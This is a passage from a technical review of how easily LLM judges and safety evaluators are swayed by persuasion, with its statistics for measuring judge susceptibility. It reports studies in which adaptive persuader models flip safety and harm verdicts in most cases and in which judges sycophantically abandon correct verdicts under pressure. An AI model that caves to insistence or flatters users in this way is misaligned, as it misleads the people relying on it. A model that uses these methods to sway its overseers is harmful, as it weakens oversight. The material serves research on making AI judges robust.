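The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

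Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the judge some evidence that it is right, and that the judge accepts the output if this evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines d′ as the distance between the average evidence for right and wrong outputs, in units of the evidence's spread, and c as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A judge with a d′ of zero can't tell right from wrong. A judge with a negative c leans towards accepting outputs, and one with a positive c leans towards rejecting them.

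The biased judge in the table accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 50 percent of wrong ones, so its d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and its c is −0.64. The stubborn judge accepts 50 and 10 percent, so its d′ is 0 − (−1.28), also 1.28, and its c is +0.64. The two judges are equally good at telling right from wrong, but the biased one accepts five times as many wrong outputs. A developer who saw only the failure rates might pay for a more capable judge when a stricter threshold would have kept out as many wrong outputs. With the stricter threshold, though, the judge would reject 50 percent of right outputs instead of 10.

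These measures also show what an argument does to a judge. When the susceptible judge hears arguments, its acceptance rates move from those of the stubborn judge to those of the biased one. Its d′ stays at 1.28, so the whole 40-point rise in failures comes from a lower threshold. Now suppose that arguments raise another judge's acceptance of wrong outputs from 10 to 50 percent but leave its acceptance of right ones at 50. Its susceptibility is also 40 points, but its d′ has fallen from 1.28 to zero. Telling the first judge to be stricter could undo the damage, while no threshold would help the second. An experimenter therefore has to record what happens to right outputs too. (The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. If it doesn't, moving the threshold can change d′ as well.)

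Language models that act as judges often have a strong bias towards accepting, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of them accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy still looked high. (People who judge whether someone is lying tend to lean towards belief too.)

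Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5 percent of invalid feedback, the highest rate of any judge, and accepted 83.8 percent of valid feedback, the lowest. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.45. A judge that accepted 96 percent of valid feedback and rejected 25 percent of invalid feedback would have about the same d′ but a c of about −1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro thus seems to have caught more errors mainly because it was less ready to accept feedback, not because it was better at telling invalid feedback from valid.

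Response bias also seems easier to change than discrimination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared eight families of system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) across 13 models. After accounting for other factors, the choice of family explained about 29 percent of the remaining variation in response bias (c), but only 8 percent of that in discrimination (d′).

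Dong and colleagues studied how models decide whether a situation calls for an action, such as using a software tool. They added a fixed direction to the internal activity of Mistral-24B, which raised the share of cases in which it used the tool from 37 to 55 percent and lowered its decision threshold, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. They also retrained four models on the outputs of their own altered copies, which shifted the threshold without significantly changing discrimination. A developer could probably adjust a judge's threshold in the same way, although judging an argument is a different task from deciding whether to use a tool.

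### Judges who hear two advocates

Susceptibility is harder to measure when there is no agreed right answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied 15 appeal court cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about it.

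Four advocate models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. The advocates always saw the facts and the legal question, and in one of two conditions they also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Each trial paired arguments by two different advocates for opposite sides of a case. All 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings, decided the same trials.

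Suttle and Lillis did not use a verdict without arguments as their baseline, because a court is supposed to hear the parties before it decides. They reasoned instead that if arguments made no difference, each advocate would win half its trials, since chance decided which side it argued. For a pair of advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials in front of a judge, the judge's pairwise persuadability is

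p₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins. Population persuadability covers all the pairs:

p_pop = Σ |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*N*

The sum runs over every pair of advocates, and *N* is the total number of trials. Both figures depend on the advocates chosen. Adding a very weak advocate, for instance, would probably raise the population score of any judge that can recognise a weak argument.

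Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 percent of trials on average. In the pairing that moved each judge most, the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 percent. These scores are slightly inflated because the formula counts a chance lead for either advocate as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that chose at random would score around 0.04.

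A judge can score low because it forms its own view of the case and holds to it, or because it cannot compare the arguments and decides at random or by which side comes first. To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. They also ran trials with one advocate, in which each judge first decided the case without arguments and then read GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. They ran these trials both with and without showing the judge its earlier verdict alongside the argument.

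| Judge | Population persuadability | Verdict changed when order reversed | Changed by one advocate, earlier verdict hidden | Changed by one advocate, earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 27% | 82% | 63% |
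| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(The first column is from the condition in which advocates saw only the facts. The table uses the higher reasoning setting for each model that has one, except GPT-5 nano, where it uses the minimal setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the later tests.)

GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in 58 percent of trials when only the order changed, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. A single advocate also changed its verdict most of the time. These results cast doubt on its apparent resistance with two advocates, where it appears even harder to persuade than GPT-5.1. Magistral Small shows the same pattern less strongly. Gemini seldom changed its verdict in any of the tests, which is consistent with relying on its own assessment.

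Some of these changes would have happened without an argument. GPT-5 nano gave its most common verdict in only 72 percent of trials when it read no arguments. Two of its verdicts could therefore disagree up to about 40 percent of the time, and this disagreement may account for as much as half of the changes in its one-advocate trials. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives up to 15 percent, more than the 7 percent of verdicts that changed, so GPT-5.1's arguments had no visible effect on it.

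Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change its earlier verdict when it could see that verdict. All four Claude set-ups showed this pattern, with increases of 31 to 59 points. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. In the two-advocate trials, where there is no single user position to agree with, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the judges least affected by who was arguing. Reports of susceptibility therefore have to state the protocol, as reports of persuader strength do.

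A judge's high persuadability score may partly reflect better legal arguments, so it is not necessarily a fault. When the same advocate argued against itself, the version that had seen the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, though only one difference was significant. Two law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, and the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. The scores measure how much the choice of advocate matters to a judge, but they can't measure how many of its verdicts were wrong.

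### Judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, measures susceptibility against a baseline. Nine models each judged a set of items without pressure and then faced up to ten turns of challenges to their verdicts. Three of the six datasets concern harmful or unsafe responses. The other three concern toxic language, whether a text was AI-written, and whether answers to political prompts hedge or refuse. Hedging and refusal are judged separately, which makes seven kinds of judgment. Each has one version with a two-way verdict, such as safe or unsafe, and one with a five-point rating, for 14 tasks in total.

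The challenges had six levels. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the baseline after ten turns. A rating counted as different only if it moved at least two points.

| Level | Challenge | Two-way verdicts changed | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild doubt ("Are you sure?") | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| 2 | A counterargument | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | An argument credited to an expert | 26.0% | 12.7% |
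| 4 | Three arguments credited to reviewers who all disagree with the judge | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| 5 | Levels 1 to 4 in random order | 37.1% | 23.7% |
| 6 | An adaptive persuader | 54.5% | 44.5% |

At level 6, a second model acts as the persuader. It reads the judge's instructions, the item and the conversation so far, then writes a message arguing against the judge's latest reasoning. The judge, which is not told that it is talking to a model, replies, and a third model checks whether the verdict has changed. This repeats for up to ten turns. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Reasoning each served as persuader on every item.

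The invented reviewers at level 4 had the strongest effect on the first turn, but their effect levelled off after about four turns. The adaptive persuader started more slowly and kept changing verdicts throughout. The study's headline range for the adaptive persuader is 62 to 91 percent, depending on the task. This is higher than the figures in the table because it counts a verdict as changed if any of the three persuaders changed it.

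Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers repeated a question, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments, judges changed between 2 and 9 percent of verdicts on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest on these tests and Grok 4.1 Reasoning the least steady. Their positions reversed under pressure, when Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19 percent of its verdicts and Claude Opus 4.6 changed 49 percent, averaged over all levels and tasks.

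The other judges changed between about 20 percent of their verdicts (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 58 percent (GPT-5). The three most resistant judges, those two Gemini models and Grok 4.1 Reasoning, were also the only three that ran with reasoning. Grok 4.1 changed 19 percent of its verdicts with reasoning and 35 percent without it. Some of the differences between judges may therefore come from their settings rather than the models themselves.

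Susceptibility also varies widely within each judge, which an average hides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 87.5 percent of its binary verdicts on whether political answers hedged, but only 17 percent of its ratings in one of the safety datasets. Mild doubt and false consensus often changed verdicts on different items, with a rank correlation of only 0.36.

Some of the instability comes from the items. Verdicts changed more often on items where the nine judges had initially disagreed, and in one safety dataset the change rate was about 10 points higher where human annotators had disagreed. The researchers had deliberately chosen borderline items. On an ordinary sample from the same dataset, change rates at levels 1 to 5 were 5 to 13 points lower, but the adaptive persuader's rate was 70 percent on both samples.

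Where the datasets had correct labels, most changes made the verdicts worse. Between 56 and 63 percent of changes at levels 1 to 5 moved away from the label, and 70 percent did at level 6. These percentages don't support the conclusion in *Jagged Judges* that sycophancy consistently overpowers accurate reassessment, because they also depend on how accurate the judges were to begin with. If a judge starts out right on 80 percent of items and gives up right and wrong verdicts equally readily, 80 percent of its changes will be for the worse. A figure near 60 percent might even mean that judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones.

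*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) finds that models were less likely to switch to a counterargument when their first answer was correct. But casually assertive rebuttals persuaded models 84.5 percent of the time, with little difference between right and wrong first answers.

### Do models persuade their own family best?

A persuader might change a judge's verdict more often when both are copies of the same model, because they may share blind spots or because the persuader may be good at anticipating how its copy reasons. *Jagged Judges* compares how often each adaptive persuader changed the verdicts of its own model, other models from the same company, and other companies' models.

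| Persuader | Itself | Same company | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% |

As a persuader, Claude Opus 4.6 did best against itself, GPT-5.4 did slightly better against its siblings, and Grok 4.1 Reasoning did worst against itself. The paper suggests that Claude may be exploiting knowledge of its own reasoning. But some judges change their verdicts more readily than others, whoever the persuader is, and this could produce much of the pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 and its sibling Sonnet were among the three judges that changed their verdicts most often overall, and Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed its verdicts least. Claude would therefore score well against itself, and Grok badly, even if persuaders had no special advantage or disadvantage against their own copies.

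A better test would compare persuaders in front of the same judge. If Claude Opus 4.6 sways a copy of itself more than GPT-5.4 does, and by a wider margin than with other judges, the pairing has an effect beyond the judge's general susceptibility. The paper's comparison keeps the persuader fixed and changes the judge, so it can't separate these two effects. The paper also describes its method as pairing persuaders and judges from different companies, which can't be true of the first two columns.

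### Why resistance alone is the wrong target

A judge has to accept correct arguments as well as resist misleading ones, because a judge that never changed its mind would have low susceptibility but couldn't be corrected. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, an early attempt to train for both, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from cases where the model should resist persuasion, another only from cases where it should accept it, and a third from an equal mix.

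The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first column is the share of cases in which the model adopted misinformation after an adversary argued for it. The other two columns come from a balanced test in which half the conversations push the model from a right answer to a wrong one and half do the reverse.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right when pushed towards a wrong answer | Right when pushed towards a right answer |
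|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training had the best result on misinformation, but the last column shows that it almost destroyed the model's ability to accept a correction. It also didn't help the model keep right answers in the balanced test, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The same problem appeared when the model was asked whether it was sure. The resist-only model lost just 0.4 points of accuracy, but it had started at 44 percent, compared with 73 percent for the original. With balanced training, accuracy was about 73 percent both before and after the question.

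The balanced model seems to have learned to compare the two answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96 percent accuracy whether a smaller version would switch answers, using little more than the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. Comparing answers works for trivia, where the model often rates the right answer as more plausible even when it has given a wrong one. It protects the judge much less when the persuader knows more and the wrong answer seems more plausible to the judge from the start.

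A judge also needs to distinguish evidence from mere insistence, and the two usually occur together in ordinary conversation. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) separates them with puzzles in which the correct probability of each answer is known. The same disagreement from a user counts as evidence if the puzzle describes the user as reliable, and as pressure if it describes the user's claims as random. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 60 percent of cases when a reliable user disagreed and in 54 percent when the user's claims were random, so the user's reliability had little effect.

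Yang and Yeung found that a model trained only to resist pressure also resisted when the pressure was reworded, but its rate of correct updating on real evidence fell to 1 percent. They argue for scoring resistance and updating separately, since a model that never updates gets a perfect score on an ordinary sycophancy test. Their own method raised both scores to 100 percent by running the model a second time on a prompt with the pressure removed and using its internal state from that run to correct its answer. But this requires someone who can remove the pressure and leave the evidence in place, which is most of the judge's job when the argument comes from a skilled persuader.

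Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when being open to challenge helps overall. Suppose a model starts with accuracy *a*, gives up a share *k* of its right answers when challenged, and corrects a share *r* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ak*

and the challenge helps if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *k*). Qwen3-4B answered 66 percent of general knowledge questions correctly. After the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", with room for a reply of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), it gave up 13.6 percent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones. The break-even point is 76 percent, so the challenge helped, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When the model had only 96 tokens for its reply, it corrected just 12.3 percent of its wrong answers and accuracy fell slightly. A test that cuts replies short can therefore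 make a model look unable to benefit from a challenge.

Lee also tried to stop the model from caving by changing its internal activity. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, it gave up 6.1 percent of its right answers before the change and none at the strongest setting. But corrections also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and accuracy stayed the same.

The best balance also depends on the persuader. Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, so there were always some errors to correct. If a persuader challenges only right answers, the term (1 − *a*)*r* disappears and every change of mind replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A stubborn judge would do best against that persuader, but would gain nothing from an adviser that challenges only wrong answers.

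## Crossed designs and how variance is divided

Persuader strength and judge susceptibility are both averages over a set of opponents. A crossed design, in which every persuader meets every judge, produces both sets of averages from the same games. It also shows whether some pairs do better or worse than the averages predict.

The standard model for such an experiment treats each result as a sum:

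yᵢⱼₖ = m + pᵢ + jⱼ + (pj)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

The result yᵢⱼₖ comes from the *k*th game between persuader *i* and judge *j*. In a typical game, the persuader defends a batch of wrong answers, and the result is the percentage that the judge accepts. The terms on the right are:

- m, the average result over all pairs
- pᵢ, the main effect of persuader *i*, or how far its average over the judges lies above or below m
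- jⱼ, the main effect of judge *j*, or how far its average over the persuaders lies above or below m
- (pj)ᵢⱼ, the matchup effect, or what is special to this persuader with this judge
- eᵢⱼₖ, noise, or what changes from one game to the next between the same two parties

If the result is a plain failure rate, jⱼ measures susceptibility only after the experimenter has subtracted the rate at which each judge fails without seeing arguments. The subtraction doesn't affect comparisons between persuaders if they all defend the same wrong answers.

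The measured outcome must also be able to differ between judges. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) crossed four debaters with seven judges. Six judges ranked the debaters identically, and the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, couldn't tell them apart. A debater's lead over its rivals therefore depended on the judge, which is a matchup effect. But the study couldn't reveal a main effect of the judge, because it counted wins. A debate normally has one winner, so every judge awards about the same number of wins however easily it is misled.

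### A worked table

Suppose three persuaders each defend wrong answers in front of three judges, with these failure rates (the figures are invented):

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader 1 | 7% | 35% | 63% | 35% |
| Persuader 2 | 10% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Persuader 3 | 13% | 45% | 77% | 45% |
| Mean | 10% | 40% | 70% | 40% |

The persuader effects are −5, 0 and +5, and the judge effects are −30, 0 and +30. For persuader 1 and judge 1, the main effects predict 40 − 5 − 30 = 5 percent. The actual figure is 7, so the matchup effect is +2. The other three corners have matchup effects of −2, −2 and +2, and the remaining cells have none.

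To divide the variance, take the effect that applies to each of the nine cells, square it and add up the results:

- Persuaders: 3 × (25 + 0 + 25) = 150
- Judges: 3 × (900 + 0 + 900) = 5,400
- Matchups: 4 × 4 = 16

The total is 5,566, so persuaders account for 2.7 percent of the variance, judges for 97.0 percent and matchups for 0.3 percent. Squaring makes the gap between judges and persuaders look larger than it is in points. The judge effects are six times as large as the persuader effects, so the judges' share of the variance is 36 times as large.

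These raw shares describe the nine cells correctly, but they are biased as estimates for persuaders and judges in general. If all nine figures were pure noise, the raw shares would still average 25 percent for persuaders, 25 percent for judges and 50 percent for matchups. Raw shares also tend to be larger for the side with more members. With two persuaders and twelve judges that vary equally, and no matchup effects, the judges' share would average about 65 percent.

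Variance components correct for both problems by estimating how much persuaders, judges and matchups would vary in the populations from which the experimenter drew them. The method of moments calculates them in two steps. The first step divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of effects that are free to vary, to get a mean square. The three persuader effects must add up to zero, so persuaders have two degrees of freedom. Judges also have two, for the same reason, and matchups have 2 × 2 = 4.

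The second step is to set each mean square equal to the value that the model predicts for it. If V(p), V(j) and V(pj) are the variances of the persuader, judge and matchup effects, then

- persuader mean square: 150/2 = 75 = V(pj) + 3V(p)
- judge mean square: 5,400/2 = 2,700 = V(pj) + 3V(j)
- matchup mean square: 16/4 = 4 = V(pj)

The solution is V(pj) = 4, V(p) = (75 − 4)/3 = 23.7 and V(j) = (2,700 − 4)/3 = 898.7. Because each pair has only one figure, V(pj) still includes noise.

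| Source | Sum of squares | Raw share | Variance component | Share of components | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaders | 150 | 2.7% | 23.7 | 2.6% | 4.9 points |
| Judges | 5,400 | 97.0% | 898.7 | 97.0% | 30.0 points |
| Matchups | 16 | 0.3% | 4.0 | 0.4% | 2.0 points |

The subtraction removes luck in the choice of opponents. The persuaders' means of 35, 40 and 45 have a variance of 25. But each mean comes from only three judges, so that variance includes a third of the matchup variance, which is 1.3. Subtracting it leaves 23.7. The correction is small here because the matchup variance is small. If the matchup mean square had been larger than 75, the estimate of the persuader component would have been negative, and researchers usually treat a negative estimate as zero.

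### When every agent plays both roles

The table has a block design, in which the persuaders and judges are different agents. In a round robin, every agent meets every other agent and plays both roles. Psychologists analyse round robins with the Social Relations Model, which *Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) explains with a team of four people. If A trusts B, A may be a trusting person (the actor effect), B may be someone everyone trusts (the partner effect), or A may trust B in particular (the relationship effect). When the outcome is a judge's error, the judge is the actor and the persuader is the partner.

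Each agent *a* now has two effects, its strength pₐ as a persuader and its susceptibility jₐ as a judge. The model also includes the correlation between them, which psychologists call generalized reciprocity. If it is positive, agents who persuade well are also easy to persuade. If it is negative, strong persuaders also resist persuasion well, and a developer could reasonably use its best persuader as its judge. If it is near zero, testing an agent in one role does not predict its performance in the other. A second correlation, dyadic reciprocity, is positive if an agent that is unusually persuasive with one particular opponent also tends to be unusually easy for that opponent to persuade.

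The model can separate all these quantities because each agent appears in several pairs. In *A Dyadic IRT Model*, Gin, Sim and colleagues (2019) derive each quantity from a covariance, which measures how far two results rise and fall together. Two games with the same judge and different persuaders share only the judge's effect, so their covariance equals V(j). Two games with the same persuader and different judges give V(p) in the same way. Estimating the correlation between strength and susceptibility requires agents to be persuader in one game and judge in another. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tutorial* that this correlation can't be estimated when each party has only one role, as with judges who rate contestants.

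A round robin has no results for an agent against itself, and this distorts simple averages. The agent that is easiest to persuade never gets to persuade itself, so it faces harder judges than its rivals do. *ARRMA*, a paper on behaviour in pairs, gives the correction. With *n* agents,

actor effect = (n − 1)²/(n² − 2n) × own mean as actor + (n − 1)/(n² − 2n) × own mean as partner − (n − 1)/(n − 2) × overall mean

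Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* includes an example table of six people. Person A averages 5.4 as actor and 3.4 as partner, and the overall mean is 4.1. Subtracting the overall mean from A's actor mean gives an actor effect of 1.3, but the formula gives 1.21. A draws lower scores than most as a partner, so A's five partners draw higher scores than average, which makes A's actor mean slightly too high.

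The same table shows a larger correction to the variance than the three-by-three example does. The six estimated actor effects have a variance of 1.772. It would be 1.894 with groups of five drawn from the same data and 2.112 with groups of four, so it depends on group size. Subtracting the part due to relationships leaves 1.306 for all three group sizes. Kenny also advises against correlating actor and partner effects unless each explains at least 10 percent of the variance, because with small components the estimated correlation can exceed 1.

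According to Kenny's *Social Relations Modeling Information* (1998), a round robin needs at least four agents and a block design needs at least two on each side. Sadab and colleagues used the social relations model for their tournament among fifteen language models.

### Telling a matchup from noise

One result per pair isn't enough to distinguish a matchup effect from chance. If persuader 1 does 2 points better than expected against judge 1, that advantage might reappear in a second game or disappear. Locke makes the same point about trust, that one rating isn't enough to tell whether A trusts B in particular or just happened to give a high rating that day.

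The variance from chance can be large. Suppose each figure in the three-by-three table is based on 100 separate wrong answers. The 40 percent in the centre then has a standard error of √(40 × 60/100), or about 5 points. Averaged over the nine cells, the variance from chance is 17.8, more than four times the matchup component of 4. Subtracting it would give a negative estimate for true matchup effects, which the experimenter would report as zero. With 1,000 answers per cell, chance would account for only 1.8 of the 4, leaving 2.2 for the matchups.

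In practice, experimenters run each pair several times. The spread of results within a pair measures noise, and with *n* games per pair,

V(pj) = (matchup mean square − noise mean square)/n

where both mean squares come from the individual games. The repeats have to be real, though. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine AI judges score each answer three times, and found that a service between the researcher and the models was storing responses. In 99.8 percent of the repeated cases, it initially returned an exact copy of the earlier response. The noise would have appeared to be zero, and any inconsistency in a judge's scoring would have passed for a stable matchup.

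Repeating games is also harder with people because they learn from earlier games, as participants did in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. With language models, the experimenter can avoid this problem by starting a fresh conversation each time.

### Questions as a third factor

Failure rates also depend on the questions. If every pair gets its own questions, a hard batch raises one pair's failure rate, and the increase looks like a matchup effect. Giving all pairs the same questions and the same assigned wrong answers prevents this.

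A persuader may be good at defending wrong answers in physics and poor at it in law, and a judge may be careless only in mathematics. The full model therefore has main effects for persuaders, judges and questions, an interaction for each pair of these factors, a three-way interaction and noise. Averaging a hundred runs of one question removes nearly all the noise for that question, but the result may not hold for other questions. If each persuader-judge pair runs each question only once, the three-way interaction can't be separated from the noise.

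The results also depend on the kind of task. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models, with the same AI listener or judge wherever a test needed one. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation among the eight most reliable tests was only 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Some of the disagreement between tests came from models refusing tasks, since agreement was about a quarter lower when refusals counted as failed attempts. A division of variance therefore applies to the task that produced it, and an experimenter who wants to generalize further needs several tasks.

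Dementaviciute and colleagues left out tournaments because a model's result in one depends on which other models take part. This is true, but a model's result in a test with one fixed listener similarly depends on that listener, and such a test provides no way to check how much.

### More questions, more judges or more persuaders

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, uses variance components to plan the next experiment. The first stage, called a G-study, estimates the components. The second, a D-study, calculates how reliable the results would be with other numbers of questions or judges. The experimenter first has to decide what the test should measure. If the aim is to rank persuaders, differences between persuaders are the signal, and their interactions with judges and questions are error. With J judges and Q questions,

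reliability = V(p) / [V(p) + V(pj)/J + V(pq)/Q + V(rest)/(J × Q)]

V(pq) is the variance from the interaction between persuaders and questions, and V(rest) is the combined variance from the three-way interaction and noise. A reliability of 1 means that repeating the experiment with different judges and questions would give the persuaders the same relative scores.

More questions reduce the last two terms but not V(pj)/J, so with a single judge, reliability cannot exceed V(p)/[V(p) + V(pj)]. If the 4 in the worked example is all true matchup variance, this ceiling is 23.7/27.7, or 0.86. With three judges it rises to 0.95. For ranking the judges, the signal is 898.7, so even a single persuader would give a ceiling above 0.99.

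Ranking persuaders is much easier than estimating how often they succeed, because differences between judges also count as error in the estimate. With one judge, the corresponding figure, called dependability, is 23.7/926.3, or 0.03. A developer who tested the three persuaders on judge 1 alone would rank them correctly but report failure rates of 7 to 13 percent, when the averages over all three judges are 35 to 45 percent.

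Anand measured such ceilings for AI judges that score chatbot answers, using 42 systems and some 350,000 judgments. Nobody was trying to persuade the judges, but the same mathematics applies with the systems in place of persuaders. On questions from MT-Bench, a standard test for chatbots, the ceiling for one judge was 0.60, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges. The judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current judges, the ceiling for one judge was 0.80 (just under the target before rounding), and five judges were enough. As Anand says, a reliability figure has no definite meaning unless the researcher states which judges were eligible.

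Having judges compare two answers instead of scoring one at a time helped more than adding judges, and raised the ceiling to 0.986. However, an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second.

Repeated runs are needed to separate matchup effects from noise, but they are usually the least efficient way to improve a ranking. Kishore (2026) illustrates this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated ratings of 120 pieces of student writing. One model with one prompt had a reliability of 0.74. Running it five times raised this to 0.78, while using three models once each raised it to 0.87. The five runs agreed closely, which could easily have led a researcher to trust the ratings too much.

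Adding persuaders improves the estimate of V(p), how much persuaders vary, but doesn't make any single persuader's score more precise. With language models, adding any of these just means paying for more calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends starting with a small crossed pilot that includes a broad set of plausible judges.

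### Yes-or-no verdicts

A single verdict is either right or wrong, but Kenny recommends the original Social Relations Model for scales, not yes-or-no outcomes. Failure rates over batches of questions avoid part of the problem, but they still can't go below 0 or above 100 percent.

Logistic models add the effects on the log-odds scale, which has no limits. In the simplest version,

log odds of failure = persuader strength − judge resistance

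so the probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^−(strength − resistance)). A persuader with strength 1 facing a judge with resistance 2 has log odds of −1, or a 27 percent chance. If its strength rises to 2, the chance becomes 50 percent. Against a judge with resistance −1, the same improvement raises the chance from 88 to 95 percent. The model therefore expects a gain of 23 points with one judge and 7 with the other, without any matchup effect. (Elo ratings have the same form, with a second persuader's rating in place of the judge's resistance.)

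Whether a matchup effect exists can thus depend on the scale. In case A of the earlier table, the strong persuader's advantage was 10 points with either judge, so there was no matchup effect. In log odds, its advantage was 0.81 with the careful judge (10 to 20 percent) but 0.44 with the careless one (60 to 70 percent). Both scales are valid, but points are better for counting failures, and log odds are usually better for predicting results for a persuader and judge that have not been paired before. A matchup effect that reverses the order of two persuaders appears on both scales.

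The formula is a version of the Rasch model from item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, were, to their knowledge, the first to apply item response theory to persuasion. The listener takes the student's place and the argument takes the question's:

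P(persuaded) = σ(αᵢ − βⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability, αᵢ is how persuadable listener *i* is, and βⱼ is how hard argument *j* is to accept. An argument's strength is therefore −βⱼ, and a listener's resistance is −αᵢ. The model has no separate term for the speaker, because Kornilova and colleagues found the effects of speaker and text hard to separate in practice. They estimate β from features of the argument, such as its style and vocabulary, so the model can also make predictions about new arguments.

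Their second version adds a third quantity, φⱼ:

P(persuaded) = σ(αᵢφⱼ − βⱼ)

An argument with a large φ works much better on persuadable listeners than on stubborn ones, while one with φ near zero works about equally well on everyone. If φ is negative, the argument works best on the listeners whom most other arguments fail to persuade. φ thus describes a matchup effect with one number per argument instead of one per argument-listener pair.

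The method needs many arguments per listener and many listeners per argument, but not every listener has to hear every argument. Kornilova and colleagues used 975 newspaper editorials with six reviewers each, about 6,300 online debates with 1,131 voters, and 7,067 campaign emails with nearly 64,000 recipients. On the editorials, a baseline that used only audience information predicted the response correctly 66 percent of the time, and the model with the editorial's text was correct 75 percent of the time. None of these outcomes is an oversight failure. An editorial counted as effective even if it only reinforced what the reviewer already thought. The emails came from organizations that chose their own recipients, so recipients who seemed persuadable may have already agreed.

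For matchups with less regular patterns, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a distance term to the Rasch model. It places language models and test questions as points on a plane, and a language model does better on nearby questions than its overall ability predicts. The same method could be used with persuaders in place of language models and judges in place of questions.

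Gin and colleagues combine item response theory with the Social Relations Model, so that several questions per pair can replace repeated games. They tested this on speed-dating data from 551 students, who rated each partner on five qualities after five minutes together, and found attraction between particular pairs that the two people's general traits did not explain. Koster and colleagues had only one yes-or-no answer per pair, which was whether each of 33 employees of a technology firm named a given colleague as a source of advice. The variance was 1.03 for being named and 0.33 for naming others. Their model fixes the pair's variance at 1 because a yes-or-no answer has no scale of its own. Pairs then accounted for about 43 percent of the variance, but with one answer per pair, this figure includes all the noise.

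### Live games and frozen transcripts

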